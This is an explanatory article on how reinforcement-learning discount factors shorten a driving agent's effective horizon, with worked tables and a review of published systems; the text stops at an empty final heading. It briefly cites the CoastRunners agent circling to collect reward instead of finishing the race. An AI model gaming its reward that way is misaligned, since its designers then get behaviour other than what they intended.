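# How a Short-Sighted Discount Factor Makes an Agent Neglect Distant Outcomes

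## What a discount factor does to an agent's goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a number that scores each result, and over many trials shifts towards behaviour that earns a high total. Before adding up these numbers, most versions of the method multiply each one by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, usually written γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. A later benefit or harm therefore adds less to the total than the same one now. With a low γ, the behaviour that scores best may take a small immediate gain that leads to a large loss later.

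In a self-driving car, the *agent* is the program that drives. It makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, an interval called the *time step*. At each step it receives a description of the situation, the *state*, which includes the car's position and speed and what the vehicles around it are doing. It responds with an *action*, such as a certain brake pressure and steering angle. One time step later, it receives a new state and a *reward*, a single number that the designers have tied to what they want from the car. Progress along the road might bring a small positive reward and a collision a large negative one. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and training the agent means changing that rule.

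An *episode* is a bounded run of a task, and no reward counts after it ends. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists the settings of published driving experiments. In one of them, a car has to cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 at every time step, loses 10 if it collides and gains 1 when it reaches its destination. The episode ends when the car succeeds, collides or runs out of time. Another experiment in the list has no time limit or stopping rule, which makes it a *continuing* task.

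### The discounted return

The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one course of events. Let r₀ be the reward that follows directly on the present action, r₁ the reward one step further ahead, and so on. The discounted return is then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

or, in words, the sum of γ^k times the reward k steps ahead. Suppose the car follows the vehicle in front too closely. It gains 1 at each of four steps for the faster progress and loses 5 at the next step, when it hits the other car's bumper. The return depends heavily on γ:

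| Steps ahead | Reward | Contribution at γ = 0 | Contribution at γ = 0.9 | Contribution at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 4 | −5 | 0 | −3.28 | −5 |
| **Return** | | **1** | **0.16** | **−1** |

At γ = 1, there is no discounting and the drive has a negative return. At γ = 0, only the first reward counts. At γ = 0.9, the collision still counts for about two thirds of its full size, but the return is slightly above zero. A car that kept its distance and earned nothing would have a return of 0, which is higher than the collision course's return at γ = 1 but lower at γ = 0.9.

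Learning algorithms rely on a quicker way to get the same figure. The return from any step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next step. If we work backwards with γ = 0.9, the return is −5 at the collision, 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 one step earlier, and −2.15, −0.94 and 0.16 at the steps before that. The same course of events is therefore worth 0.16 at the start and −3.5 just before the collision, when most of the gains are in the past and the loss is close.

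Because the future is rarely certain, the agent maximises the *expected* return, which is the average return over all the courses of events a policy may lead to, weighted by their probability. Discounting is part of this average before any learning takes place. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that the discount factor is part of the objective. Two agents with the same rewards but different values of γ have different goals, in the sense that the best policy may differ between them.

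Discounting has some welcome effects. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it generally favours reaching a goal sooner: at γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A designer who wants a car to arrive promptly therefore gets some of that behaviour without having to write it into the reward.

The standard reasons for a γ below 1 are mathematical, though. In a continuing task the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, and, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, note, nobody can rank two policies whose totals are both infinite; with bounded rewards, any γ below 1 makes the sum finite. It also makes the backward calculation above a contraction, which means that each full pass over the states shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ,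 so repeated passes converge on the correct values. Neither reason requires that later outcomes matter less to anyone, and neither applies to a task with a fixed end, where γ = 1 is perfectly usable. (Practitioners also lower γ for statistical reasons, to make learning from limited data easier.)

### Half-life and effective horizon

The weights γ^k shrink at every step but never reach zero. Researchers commonly describe how fast they shrink with one of two numbers.

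The *half-life* is the delay after which a reward counts for half as much as an immediate one. Solving γ^n = 1/2 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln γ time steps, which is 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9, 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 693 steps at γ = 0.999. The same formula works for discounting past outcomes, and *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) uses it to describe how quickly they lose weight in a running total.

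The *effective horizon* is 1/(1−γ) time steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and 1,000 at 0.999. This is the sum of the weights on all rewards, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so at γ = 0.99 the infinite future carries as much weight as 100 steps at full value. If rewards are instead left undiscounted, but the process continues after each step only with probability γ and otherwise stops for good, the expected number of steps is also 1/(1−γ), and the expected sum of rewards equals the discounted return. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) accordingly describes the discounted problem as a "softened" version of a problem with a fixed end. The equivalence is mathematical and holds even if the real task has no risk of stopping early.

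When γ is close to 1, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, although the word "horizon" suggests that the agent sees nothing there. The share of the weight beyond the next n steps is γ^n. For γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the share beyond it is 0.366. As γ approaches 1, this share approaches 1/e, or about 37%. A reward exactly at the horizon also counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes rewards as dropping out of account *far* beyond the effective horizon.

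*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an agent's horizon as the number of steps needed to contain all but a chosen share ε of the total weight. For the ordinary discount factor, this is log ε / log γ steps, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, 299 steps cover 95% of the weight and 459 steps cover 99%. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life, which *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* suggests as its "effective horizon". "Effective horizon" therefore has more than one meaning in the literature, and figures of 69 and 459 steps may describe the same agent. Here it always means 1/(1−γ).

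All these figures are in time steps. Converting them to seconds requires the length of a step, which γ does not specify. Both driving experiments described above used γ = 0.99, but their effective horizons differed. The intersection car had time steps of 200 milliseconds and an effective horizon of 20 seconds, while the car in the continuing task had time steps of 2 seconds and an effective horizon of 200 seconds. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

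### Four causes of short-sighted behaviour

Suppose the car speeds up towards a traffic jam and has to brake hard. This is short-sighted, but at least four different faults could cause it: a low discount factor, an episode that ends too early, a reward that measures only immediate results, or an inability to predict. People call all four short-sighted, but raising the discount factor, γ, fixes only the first.

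A low γ shrinks later rewards gradually. At γ = 0, the agent is, in Murphy's terms, completely *myopic* and maximises only its immediate reward. Between 0 and 1, a lower γ makes the agent more short-sighted, and whether a given value is too low depends on how long consequences take to arrive in the task.

Unlike discounting, the end of an episode removes later rewards altogether. In the intersection experiment, episodes with a clear view lasted at most 20 seconds, or 100 steps. A collision on the last of those steps keeps about 37% of its weight. A collision one step later would have no weight, even with γ = 1, because the episode is over. A task with a fixed end needs no discount factor, and every reward before the end can count in full. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes avoiding "discounting bias", a systematic tilt towards short-term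 reward, as an advantage of the fixed-end formulation. With a fixed end, the best action may also change as the deadline approaches, because fewer decisions remain, whereas in an endless discounted task the agent loses nothing by following one unchanging rule.

A reward that measures only immediate results is a fault in what the designers chose to count, and changing the discount factor can't fix it. Murphy describes an advertising system in which the state is the web page the user is viewing, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the reward is a click. If a buyer regrets the purchase a month later, the regret adds nothing to the sum of rewards. Raising γ to 1 would give later clicks their full value but still leave the regret at zero. Similarly, if the car's reward covers progress and collisions but not brake wear, the car may ruin its brakes at any γ, except insofar as worn brakes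 later cause a collision.

An agent's inability to predict outcomes is a fault in its information or its learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a robot that receives only its current camera image. The same image can occur at different speeds, so the same action can lead to different results, and the robot cannot tell from the image which to expect. A car with this defect may fail to brake for a lorry because a single frame does not show whether the lorry is moving. The agent needs a better state, such as one that includes several recent frames or a direct measurement of speed. A higher γ would only give more weight to a collision that the agent still could not connect with its own actions.

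A "short-sighted" agent, one with a low γ, can predict a distant event accurately and still give it little weight. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 per step at γ = 0.99, and its model predicts, correctly and with certainty, a collision 500 steps ahead that carries a reward of −100. The weight of that step is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, so the collision adds about −0.66 to the return, which is smaller in size than the reward for a single step of ordinary driving. An agent with γ = 1 that believed the collision had a 0.66% chance of happening would arrive at the same number and, for this decision, act the same way. Better sensors or a better model could correct that agent's underestimate of the danger, but they would not help the agent with γ = 0.99, because its prediction was already right.

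Discounting can make an agent fail to reach its goal even in a planning problem where the algorithm has a complete map and every action has one certain result. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) studies such deterministic problems and derives conditions under which this happens. For example, waiting forever at a small cost per step has an infinite total cost without discounting and a finite one with it. If the finite total is lower than the cost of reaching the goal, the optimal discounted plan is to stay in place.

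## How much weight an event keeps after ten, thirty or sixty seconds

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 600 steps in a minute. With γ = 0.99, a reward one minute away keeps 0.99^600, or about 0.24%, of its weight. Neither setting is unusual. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives 100 milliseconds as a common step length in autonomous driving and says that papers on deep reinforcement learning usually use a γ of 0.99 or less.

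The table shows one reward at increasing delays. The fourth column shows how large a delayed reward must be to add as much to the return as an immediate reward of 1.

| Delay | Steps | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Size that equals 1 now | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 | 0.904 | 1.1 | 0.990 |
| 6.9 s | 69 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.933 |
| 10 s | 100 | 0.366 | 2.7 | 0.905 |
| 20 s | 200 | 0.134 | 7.5 | 0.819 |
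| 30 s | 300 | 0.049 | 20 | 0.741 |
| 60 s | 600 | 0.0024 | 416 | 0.549 |

An event's weight halves with every 6.9 seconds of delay. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 190 metres in that time and about 1.7 kilometres in a minute. If its motorway exit is 1.7 kilometres away, the penalty for missing it must be 416 times as large as a small immediate gain to cancel that gain out.

Even rewards that continue forever add little to the present return if they start a minute from now. Suppose the car will earn 1 at every step from step 600, one minute ahead, onwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on those steps add up to 0.0024/(1 − 0.99), or 0.24, so all those rewards together add less than a quarter of what a single immediate reward of 1 would.

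Knox recommends working out how long a reward takes to fall to 10%, 1% and 0.1% of its full value. For this car, those times are 22.9, 45.8 and 68.7 seconds. As the car drives toward an event, the event's weight grows tenfold every 22.9 seconds.

Small changes in γ have a large effect when γ is close to 1. An event's weight falls to 10% after 2.19 seconds at γ = 0.9 and after 230 seconds at γ = 0.999. A designer who wants an event one minute away to keep half its weight can solve γ^600 = 0.5, which gives γ = 0.99885. Rounding that to two decimals would give 1.00, which removes discounting entirely.

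### From steps to seconds

If a step lasts Δt seconds, the agent takes 1/Δt steps per second. Over one second the weight shrinks by the factor

γ_second = γ_step^(1/Δt)

and solving for the other factor gives

γ_step = γ_second^Δt = e^(−ρΔt), where ρ = −ln γ_second.

The number ρ is a discount rate per second, like a continuously compounded interest rate. A reward t seconds away has the weight e^(−ρt), which does not include the step length. For the car, γ_second is 0.99^10, or 0.904, and ρ is 0.1005, so the weights shrink by almost a tenth every second.

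A discount factor close to 1 per step can still shrink an event's weight sharply within seconds. In one of their tests, De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, set γ to 0.5 per second. They note that this may look too small to be representative, but it equals about 0.98 per step for a robot that samples every 30 milliseconds. At that setting, the robot gives an event ten seconds away about a thousandth of its full weight.

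Suppose an engineer lets the car react faster by raising its rate from 10 decisions a second to 50, and leaves γ at 0.99. The effective horizon is still 100 steps, but these now last two seconds instead of ten. The half-life drops from 6.9 seconds to 1.4. An event ten seconds away keeps a weight of 0.0066, down from 0.366, and an event thirty seconds away keeps less than a millionth of its weight.

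*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) generalizes this. With a fixed γ, the horizon in physical time is roughly Δt/(1−γ), which goes to zero as the steps shrink, so the agent becomes "increasingly short-sighted". If the discount factor per step is instead γ_second^Δt, the horizon approaches −1/ln γ_second, or 1/ρ. The upgraded car needs a discount factor of 0.904^0.02, or about 0.998, per step to keep the same horizon as before.

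The rewards also need adjusting. Tallec and colleagues treat a reward as a rate and multiply it by the step length. If the car earns 1 per step for making progress, the upgrade raises that reward from 10 to 50 per second, while the one-off penalty for a collision stays the same. An engineer who corrects γ but not the progress reward therefore makes the collision penalty one-fifth as large relative to the reward for progress. To restore the balance, the progress reward has to fall to 0.2 per step, with the collision penalty unchanged.

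### Holding one action for several frames

A driving simulator advances in short intervals called frames. Designers often use *frame skipping*, where the agent chooses an action only every few frames and the car repeats it in between. A "step" can then mean either one frame or one decision, and the horizon in seconds depends on whether γ applies per frame or per decision.

The appendix to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes how Chen and colleagues trained a car to cross a roundabout in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each frame lasts 100 milliseconds, and the car holds each action for four frames. The simulator computes a reward at every frame, and the agent receives the sum of those four rewards. The agent applies γ = 0.99 once per decision, every 400 milliseconds, so its effective horizon is 40 seconds. If it discounted at every frame instead, each decision would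 multiply later weights by 0.99^4, or 0.961, and the horizon would be 10 seconds.

Actions of varying length complicate the choice. Isele and colleagues' intersection car, from the previous section, has 200-millisecond steps but can hold an action for two, four or eight of them. The appendix gives γ = 0.99 for this car. If the car discounts once per decision, a reward eight seconds away has a weight of 0.67 when it takes 40 single-step actions to reach, but 0.95 when it takes five eight-step actions. The car could then make a later success look better by choosing longer actions, or a later collision look milder by choosing shorter ones, without changing when either happens. Discounting by elapsed time, which means using γ^8 for an eight-step action, removes this distortion. The appendix gives no rule for discounting the longer actions.

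### What published driving systems used

The same appendix lists the specifications of ten driving papers, and eight of them give enough detail to convert the discounting into seconds. The eight systems are the roundabout car; the intersection car; CIRL, an urban driving system that combines imitation with reinforcement learning; a race-driving agent by Jaritz and colleagues; an urban driving agent by Toromanoff and colleagues; a planner by Wang and colleagues that picks high-level manoeuvres; the lane-changing agent by Huegle and colleagues, whose continuing task appeared in the previous section; and LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. The half-lives and weights below are calculated from the listed γ and step length, assuming γ applies once per listed step.

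| System | γ | Step length | Half-life | Weight at 10 s | Weight at 30 s | Obtained by correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | 0.9 | 100 ms | 0.66 s | 0.00003 | below 10⁻¹³ | neither |
| Jaritz and colleagues | 0.99 | 33 ms | 2.3 s | 0.049 | 0.0001 | γ and step length |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 0.99 | 100 ms | 6.9 s | 0.366 | 0.049 | γ |
| Isele and colleagues | 0.99 | 200 ms | 13.8 s | 0.605 | 0.221 | γ |
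| Chen and colleagues | 0.99 | 400 ms | 27.6 s | 0.778 | 0.471 | γ |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.99 | about 1 s | about 69 s | 0.904 | 0.740 | neither |
| Huegle and colleagues | 0.99 | 2 s | 138 s | 0.951 | 0.860 | γ |
| LeTS-Drive | 1 | 100 ms | none | 1 | 1 | γ |

Six of these systems use a γ of 0.99, but their half-lives range from 2.3 seconds to more than two minutes. Without the step length, the published γ is almost useless for judging how far ahead a car looks. The race car averaged about 73 km/h, so it travelled about 47 metres in 2.3 seconds, on a course nearly ten kilometres long.

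CIRL is by far the most short-sighted, with a half-life of 0.66 seconds. Its reward function gives a penalty of 100 for hitting another vehicle, but a crash ten seconds ahead lowers the present return by only 0.003. The car may still avoid crashes, because a driver rarely has to act ten seconds early. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, can stop in time if it starts one second before it would hit a stationary obstacle, when the crash still has about a third of its weight. Gentle braking, at 2 metres per second squared, has to start about four seconds before, when the weight is around 1%. This discounting may therefore be adequate for emergency stops but give the car very little incentive to slow down early.

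LeTS-Drive shows that γ = 1 can work in a driving task with a fixed end. It stopped each run after 120 seconds. It left the runs that hit this limit out of the data used to estimate future returns, which made the estimates somewhat optimistic.

The table omits two papers because converting their horizons into seconds would be guesswork. For the paper that introduced CARLA, the first author only suspects that γ was 0.99, and the step length of 100 milliseconds is inferred from other work with the simulator. In the paper by Min and colleagues, γ is 0.99 and a step is one simulator frame, but the first author did not know how much simulated time a frame represents, so the car's horizon can't be converted into seconds.

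Only one of the ten papers, CIRL, gave its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length in full. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* obtained the missing details of the other nine by writing to the researchers. It conjectures that such omissions go along with flaws in the reward design, but has not tested this. It also estimates returns for nine of the ten tasks without discounting, on the view that the papers discount mainly to help the learning algorithm. Whether discounting belongs in the goal is a separate question from the arithmetic here.

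The settings in the central example are still in use. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) presents an open framework for training driving agents on recorded traffic. The simulation runs at ten steps a second, and the settings for soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, include a discount of 0.99. Each scenario lasts nine seconds, but the first second usually replays the recording, so the agent acts for about eight. When it takes its first action, a collision at the very end still has a weight of 0.45.

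In this case the end of the scenario limits the agent more than γ does. Anything after the ninth second has no weight unless the algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Knox advises adding this estimate whenever a run stops for a reason other than success or failure. One of the trained policies completed 97.4% of the scenarios from a large public dataset, which suggests that a γ of 0.99 is adequate for tasks of this length. The result doesn't show whether 0.99 is adequate for a drive whose consequences take a minute to arrive.

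Incomplete specifications still appear in recent work. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey of reward design and responds to its criticisms with a new reward function. The paper lists 21 of the function's parameters but gives no value for γ or the step length, Δt. The main change is a penalty for driving too close to other vehicles, in addition to the one for collisions. In the lightest traffic tested, adding this penalty reduced the collision rate from 35.5% to 19.6%. Part of the benefit may come from timing, since a penalty for an unsafe gap arrives seconds before the crash and is therefore discounted less. Readers cannot estimate how large that part is without γ and the step length.

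### Learning when the steps are very short

Making decisions more often ought to help a car, because it can react sooner. Correcting γ keeps the horizon constant, but *Q-learning* then has a different problem. Q-learning is a family of methods that estimate, for each action in each state, the return from taking that action for one step and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate.

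The action an agent takes for one very short step hardly affects its return. Suppose that braking is better than coasting by 1 for every second it lasts, and that the return from the current state is around 10. The estimates for the two actions then differ by 0.1 with steps of 100 milliseconds, but by only 0.001 with steps of one millisecond. A neural network that errs by 0.02 can still rank the actions with the longer steps, but its ranking is close to chance with the shorter ones. Tallec and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to the step length, so in continuous time the estimates contain no information about which action is better.

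Their remedy builds on Baird's 1994 work. The algorithm learns the state's value separately from each action's *advantage*, which is the action's estimated value minus the state's value, and divides the advantage by the step length. In the braking example, the rescaled gap is 1 in both cases. They also scale the learning rates with the step length and make the random variations in the agent's actions persist over time, since independent variations at every millisecond would mostly cancel out.

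In the experiments, standard deep Q-learning methods performed worse as the time steps got shorter, while the new algorithm performed similarly over a wide range of step lengths. Both used the corrected γ, so a shrinking horizon cannot explain the difference. If a controller behaves worse after an engineer speeds it up, the cause may be an uncorrected γ, the learning method's sensitivity to short steps, or both.

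Later work has mostly refined the choice of step length. De Asis and Sutton mention Farrahi and Mahmood's 2023 guidelines for adjusting an algorithm's settings when the step length changes. *Actor-Critic with variable time discretization via sustained actions* (2023) describes an algorithm that holds each action for longer early in training, so that there are fewer decisions between the start and the goal. It shortens the actions later for finer control. On four simulated walking and running robots, it learned more efficiently than the leading algorithms it was compared with. The best step length differed between robots, so there is no universal value to recommend.

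De Asis and Sutton themselves found a smaller error, in the way the usual return treats the first reward. That reward gets full weight, although it reaches the agent only one step after the action. If rewards arrive at the end of each step, a return that follows the clock should discount the first one too:

G = γ^(Δ₁) R₁Δ₁ + γ^(Δ₁+Δ₂) R₂Δ₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor per second, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the lengths of the first two steps. When all steps are equally long, the extra discount multiplies every return by the same number, so it doesn't change any decision. For the car with γ = 0.99, that number is 0.99.

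On real hardware, the length of a step varies, so the correction can matter. De Asis and Sutton simulated a motor-driven arm whose steps varied randomly around an average of 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, with a 1% chance of a delay of about a second, like one caused by a communication error. They set γ to 0.25 per second, so a reward that arrives after such a delay counts for about a quarter of its value under the corrected return and in full under the usual one. With both versions well tuned, the corrected return never did worse over 100 runs and sometimes did clearly better, with a larger advantage at longer steps. They tested only one simple algorithm on one task, and both versions already discounted later rewards by elapsed time.

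## When a small weight changes the agent's choice

A small weight on a later event matters only if it changes what the agent does. Take an action that brings a gain of g now and, n steps later, causes a loss of L with probability p. The alternative brings neither. The gain adds g to the expected return and the loss subtracts γ^n·p·L, so the agent takes the action when

g > γ^n · p · L

An agent that doesn't discount takes it only when g > p·L. Discounting therefore changes the decision when g lies between γ^n·p·L and p·L. Solving the first inequality for n gives the break-even delay, beyond which the agent accepts the loss:

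n = ln(pL/g) / (−ln γ)

The table applies this to the car with γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second.

| Loss as a multiple of the gain | Break-even delay, certain loss | Break-even delay, 1% chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.8 s | 0 s |
| 1,000 | 68.7 s | 22.9 s |
| 1,000,000 | 137.5 s | 91.6 s |
| 1,000,000,000 | 206.2 s | 160.4 s |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the loss, so making the loss ten times larger adds 22.9 seconds. Even if a designer made the penalty for a crash a million times the size of a small gain, the car would still accept a crash that was sure to happen two and a half minutes later to get that gain. Raising γ to 0.999 has a much larger effect than raising the penalty, because it makes every delay in the table about ten times longer.

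Many risky habits bring a small reward at every step until something goes wrong. If the car gains g at each of the n steps before the loss, the discounted gains add up to g(1−γ^n)/(1−γ), and the loss has to exceed g(γ^(−n) − 1)/(1−γ) to deter it. For a delay of one minute, or 600 steps, the loss has to exceed about 41,500g. Without discounting, any loss larger than 600g would be enough.

A disaster can also be the loss of everything good that would have followed. If the car earns a reward of 1 per step, all its rewards from one minute onwards add only 0.24 to its present return. A one-off bonus of 0.25 is therefore enough to make it choose an action that permanently ends those later rewards.

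Discounting also favours postponing a disaster over preventing it. For example, the car's engine may be overheating and due to fail in 69 steps, with a loss of 100. Stopping to let it cool loses 30 and removes the danger. Easing off briefly loses 5 and delays the failure by another 229 steps. The discounted loss is 50 for doing nothing, 30 for stopping and 10 for easing off, because the postponed failure counts for only about 5. The car therefore eases off, and 229 steps later it faces the same choice and eases off again. After seven rounds it has lost 35, more than it would have lost by stopping once, and the failure is again 69 steps away. If both remedies then become unavailable, the engine fails anyway.

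### Forgoing a distant benefit

The same inequality applies to benefits. An agent passes up a later benefit B when the reward it would lose now to obtain B exceeds γ^n·p·B. If a lane change lowers the car's reward by 1 now and raises it by 100 a minute later, the later gain is worth only 0.24 now, so the car stays in its lane.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, an unreviewed work in progress, studies a task that isolates this mistake. The agent starts in a state where it can stay for ever and collect a tiny reward ε at every step. It can instead travel for H steps without any reward, to a state where it can collect 1 at every step for ever. Staying is worth ε/(1−γ) and travelling is worth γ^H/(1−γ), so staying wins when

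ε > γ^H

Denis calls such tasks "distracting". If the journey takes 600 steps and γ is 0.99, any ε above 0.0024 keeps the agent at the start. With ε = 0.01, the agent gives up 99% of the reward it could earn at every step after the first 600. Without discounting, the agent would miss 6 in rewards during the journey and make that up within seven steps of arriving.

Travelling is the better choice when γ exceeds ε^(1/H). For ε = 0.01, this threshold is 0.955 for a journey of 100 steps, 0.9924 for 600 and 0.9992 for 6,000. If the small reward is r, the large one is R and the distance between them is D steps, the threshold is (r/R)^(1/D). A designer who knows all three numbers can calculate a sufficient γ. Denis proves that if the designer knows only two of them, any γ they choose will be too low for some task consistent with those two.

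Denis also suggests that this pattern may explain why a program OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles collecting rewards instead of finishing the race. OpenAI attributes the behavior to a faulty reward function. Denis's explanation works only if finishing carries enough reward for a far-sighted agent to prefer it. Otherwise, the boat would keep circling even with a higher γ.

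### The Blackwell threshold

Denis's task has a threshold above which one policy stays best as γ approaches 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has at least one such policy, now called *Blackwell-optimal*. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) set out the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. For a fixed policy and starting state, the expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so it is zero either everywhere or at only finitely many values of γ. Only finitely many policies need to be compared, because it is enough to consider those that assign one fixed action to each state. There is therefore a last value of γ below 1 at which any ranking changes, and the policy that is best just above that value stays best for all higher γ below 1.

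Denis uses this to define short-sightedness. Let γ* be the discount factor at or above which a Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal. Any γ below γ* is *myopic*, and so is a policy learned with it. Denis compares this to a child who eats sweets before bed. The choice is optimal at γ = 0, but a parent objects because the parent also counts the bad night and the next day. By this definition, γ = 0.99 is also myopic in the distracting task with ε = 0.01 and a journey of 600 steps.

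Denis proposes measuring the loss from a myopic discount with *Blackwell regret*, the expected return of the Blackwell-optimal policy minus that of the learned policy, with both evaluated at γ* or the training discount, whichever is higher. Judging a policy by a more far-sighted standard than the one used in training is sound, but the formula doesn't always detect the loss. At exactly γ*, staying and travelling are worth the same, so an agent that starts at the small reward and never leaves has zero regret, contrary to Denis's claim that a myopic γ always produces positive regret. A higher evaluation discount reveals the loss, since at 0.999 staying is worth 10 and travelling about 549.

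Raising γ doesn't always improve the decision. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Action B gives 6 after one step and −8 after two. Action C gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two. There are no other rewards. The table shows each action's return at several values of γ.

| γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **1** | 0.52 | 0.25 |
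| 0.4 | 1 | **1.12** | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | **1** | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | **1** | −2 | 0.89 |

At γ = 0.1, the agent considers only the immediate reward and happens to choose the action that is also best without discounting. At 0.4, it gives the later reward of 6 enough weight to change its choice but gives too little to the loss of 8 that follows, so it ends up with −2. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that even with two policies, the preferred one can switch back and forth any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. A designer who raises γ a little and sees worse behaviour therefore can't conclude that a long horizon is harmful in that task. By Denis's definition, 0.1 is a myopic discount factor here, although the policy it produces is correct.

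In this example, action A is optimal at every γ from 0.5 upwards, so γ* is 0.5. But A and C tie at 0.75, and an algorithm that solves the task at that value may return C, which isn't Blackwell-optimal. Above 0.75, every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this higher threshold the *Blackwell discount factor* and note that earlier work, including the survey by Dewanto and Gallagher, often confused it with γ*. In Denis's distracting task, the two values are the same.

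The threshold can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews constructions in which the effective horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3) steps for a task with n states. For 60 states, that is about a million steps, or 29 hours at ten steps a second. These are worst cases, built with random transitions to make the threshold as high as possible, so we can infer little from them about a typical driving task. The paper also derives upper limits on the threshold, but these require whole-number rewards and transition probabilities that are fractions with a known common denominator. Without such a restriction, the number of states alone does not limit how close to 1 the threshold can be.

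A suitable γ is easier to guarantee when tasks have a fixed end. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each reasoning problem given to a language model as such a task. Each problem then has a threshold below 1, and for any finite collection of problems, a γ above the highest threshold preserves an undiscounted optimum in all of them. A designer still has to find such a γ.

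### Near-ties and approximate learning

A γ above the threshold guarantees the right policy only if the agent calculates returns exactly. Learning algorithms estimate them, and near the threshold they have to distinguish between two almost equal returns. Denis calls a state where this happens a *pivot state*. In the distracting task, the pivot state is the starting point, where a small error determines whether the agent stays forever or leaves.

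Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that comes with a guarantee: with a chosen probability, it returns a policy whose value is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The task was a distracting one with a threshold of about 0.847. In the first set of runs, γ was above the threshold by less than one ten-billionth, and the tolerance was 0.05. All five runs settled on the small reward, after an average of 26 billion samples. In the second set, γ was 0.85 and the tolerance was 0.1. All five runs found the large reward, after about 100 billion samples. (Denis gives the distance between 0.85 and the threshold as about 0.015, but the printed values of γ put it at about 0.003.)

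The guarantee held even in the failed runs, because staying put was within the tolerance. At γ = 0.85, the measured difference in value between the two policies was about 0.0025, far smaller than the tolerance of 0.1, so the algorithm could have returned either policy and still met the guarantee. A small error in estimated value can therefore hide a permanent difference in reward. The experiment covers one small task and ten runs, but the same arithmetic applies whenever two policies have nearly equal values.

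Setting γ very close to 1 creates a different numerical problem. Two policies may earn the same in the long run but different amounts before that. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this difference may be lost at such a γ because computers work with finite precision. They recommend a γ above the threshold but below a practical upper limit, which depends on the implementation.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) shows a similar effect in a simulated agent that has nothing to learn. AIμ is a theoretical agent, related to the AIXI model of general intelligence, that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises expected discounted reward. The simulated agent approximates AIμ by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead. At every step, it can take an immediate reward of 4, which returns it to the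 start. If it declines six times in a row, it receives 1,000 on the sixth step, and the cycle begins again.

Lamont and colleagues ran the agent for 200 steps at each γ from 0.1 to 1, in increments of 0.1. With γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the small reward and earned 792 in total. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always waited and earned 33,000, about 42 times as much. At 0.5, it sometimes took the small reward and sometimes waited.

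The agent knew its environment, so ignorance can't explain its low totals, and discounting explains only some of them. Given the simulation's rewards and delays, an exact planner would switch to waiting at a γ of about 0.36. At 0.4, always waiting is worth 10.3 and always taking the small reward is worth 6.7, yet the agent took the small reward. At 0.5, the values are about 32 and 8, but the agent still wavered. Lamont and colleagues attribute the wavering to inaccuracies in the search for the best plan. The same inaccuracies probably account for the result at 0.4, and they made the agent more short-sighted than its discount factor alone would have.

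### Why the agent doesn't correct itself

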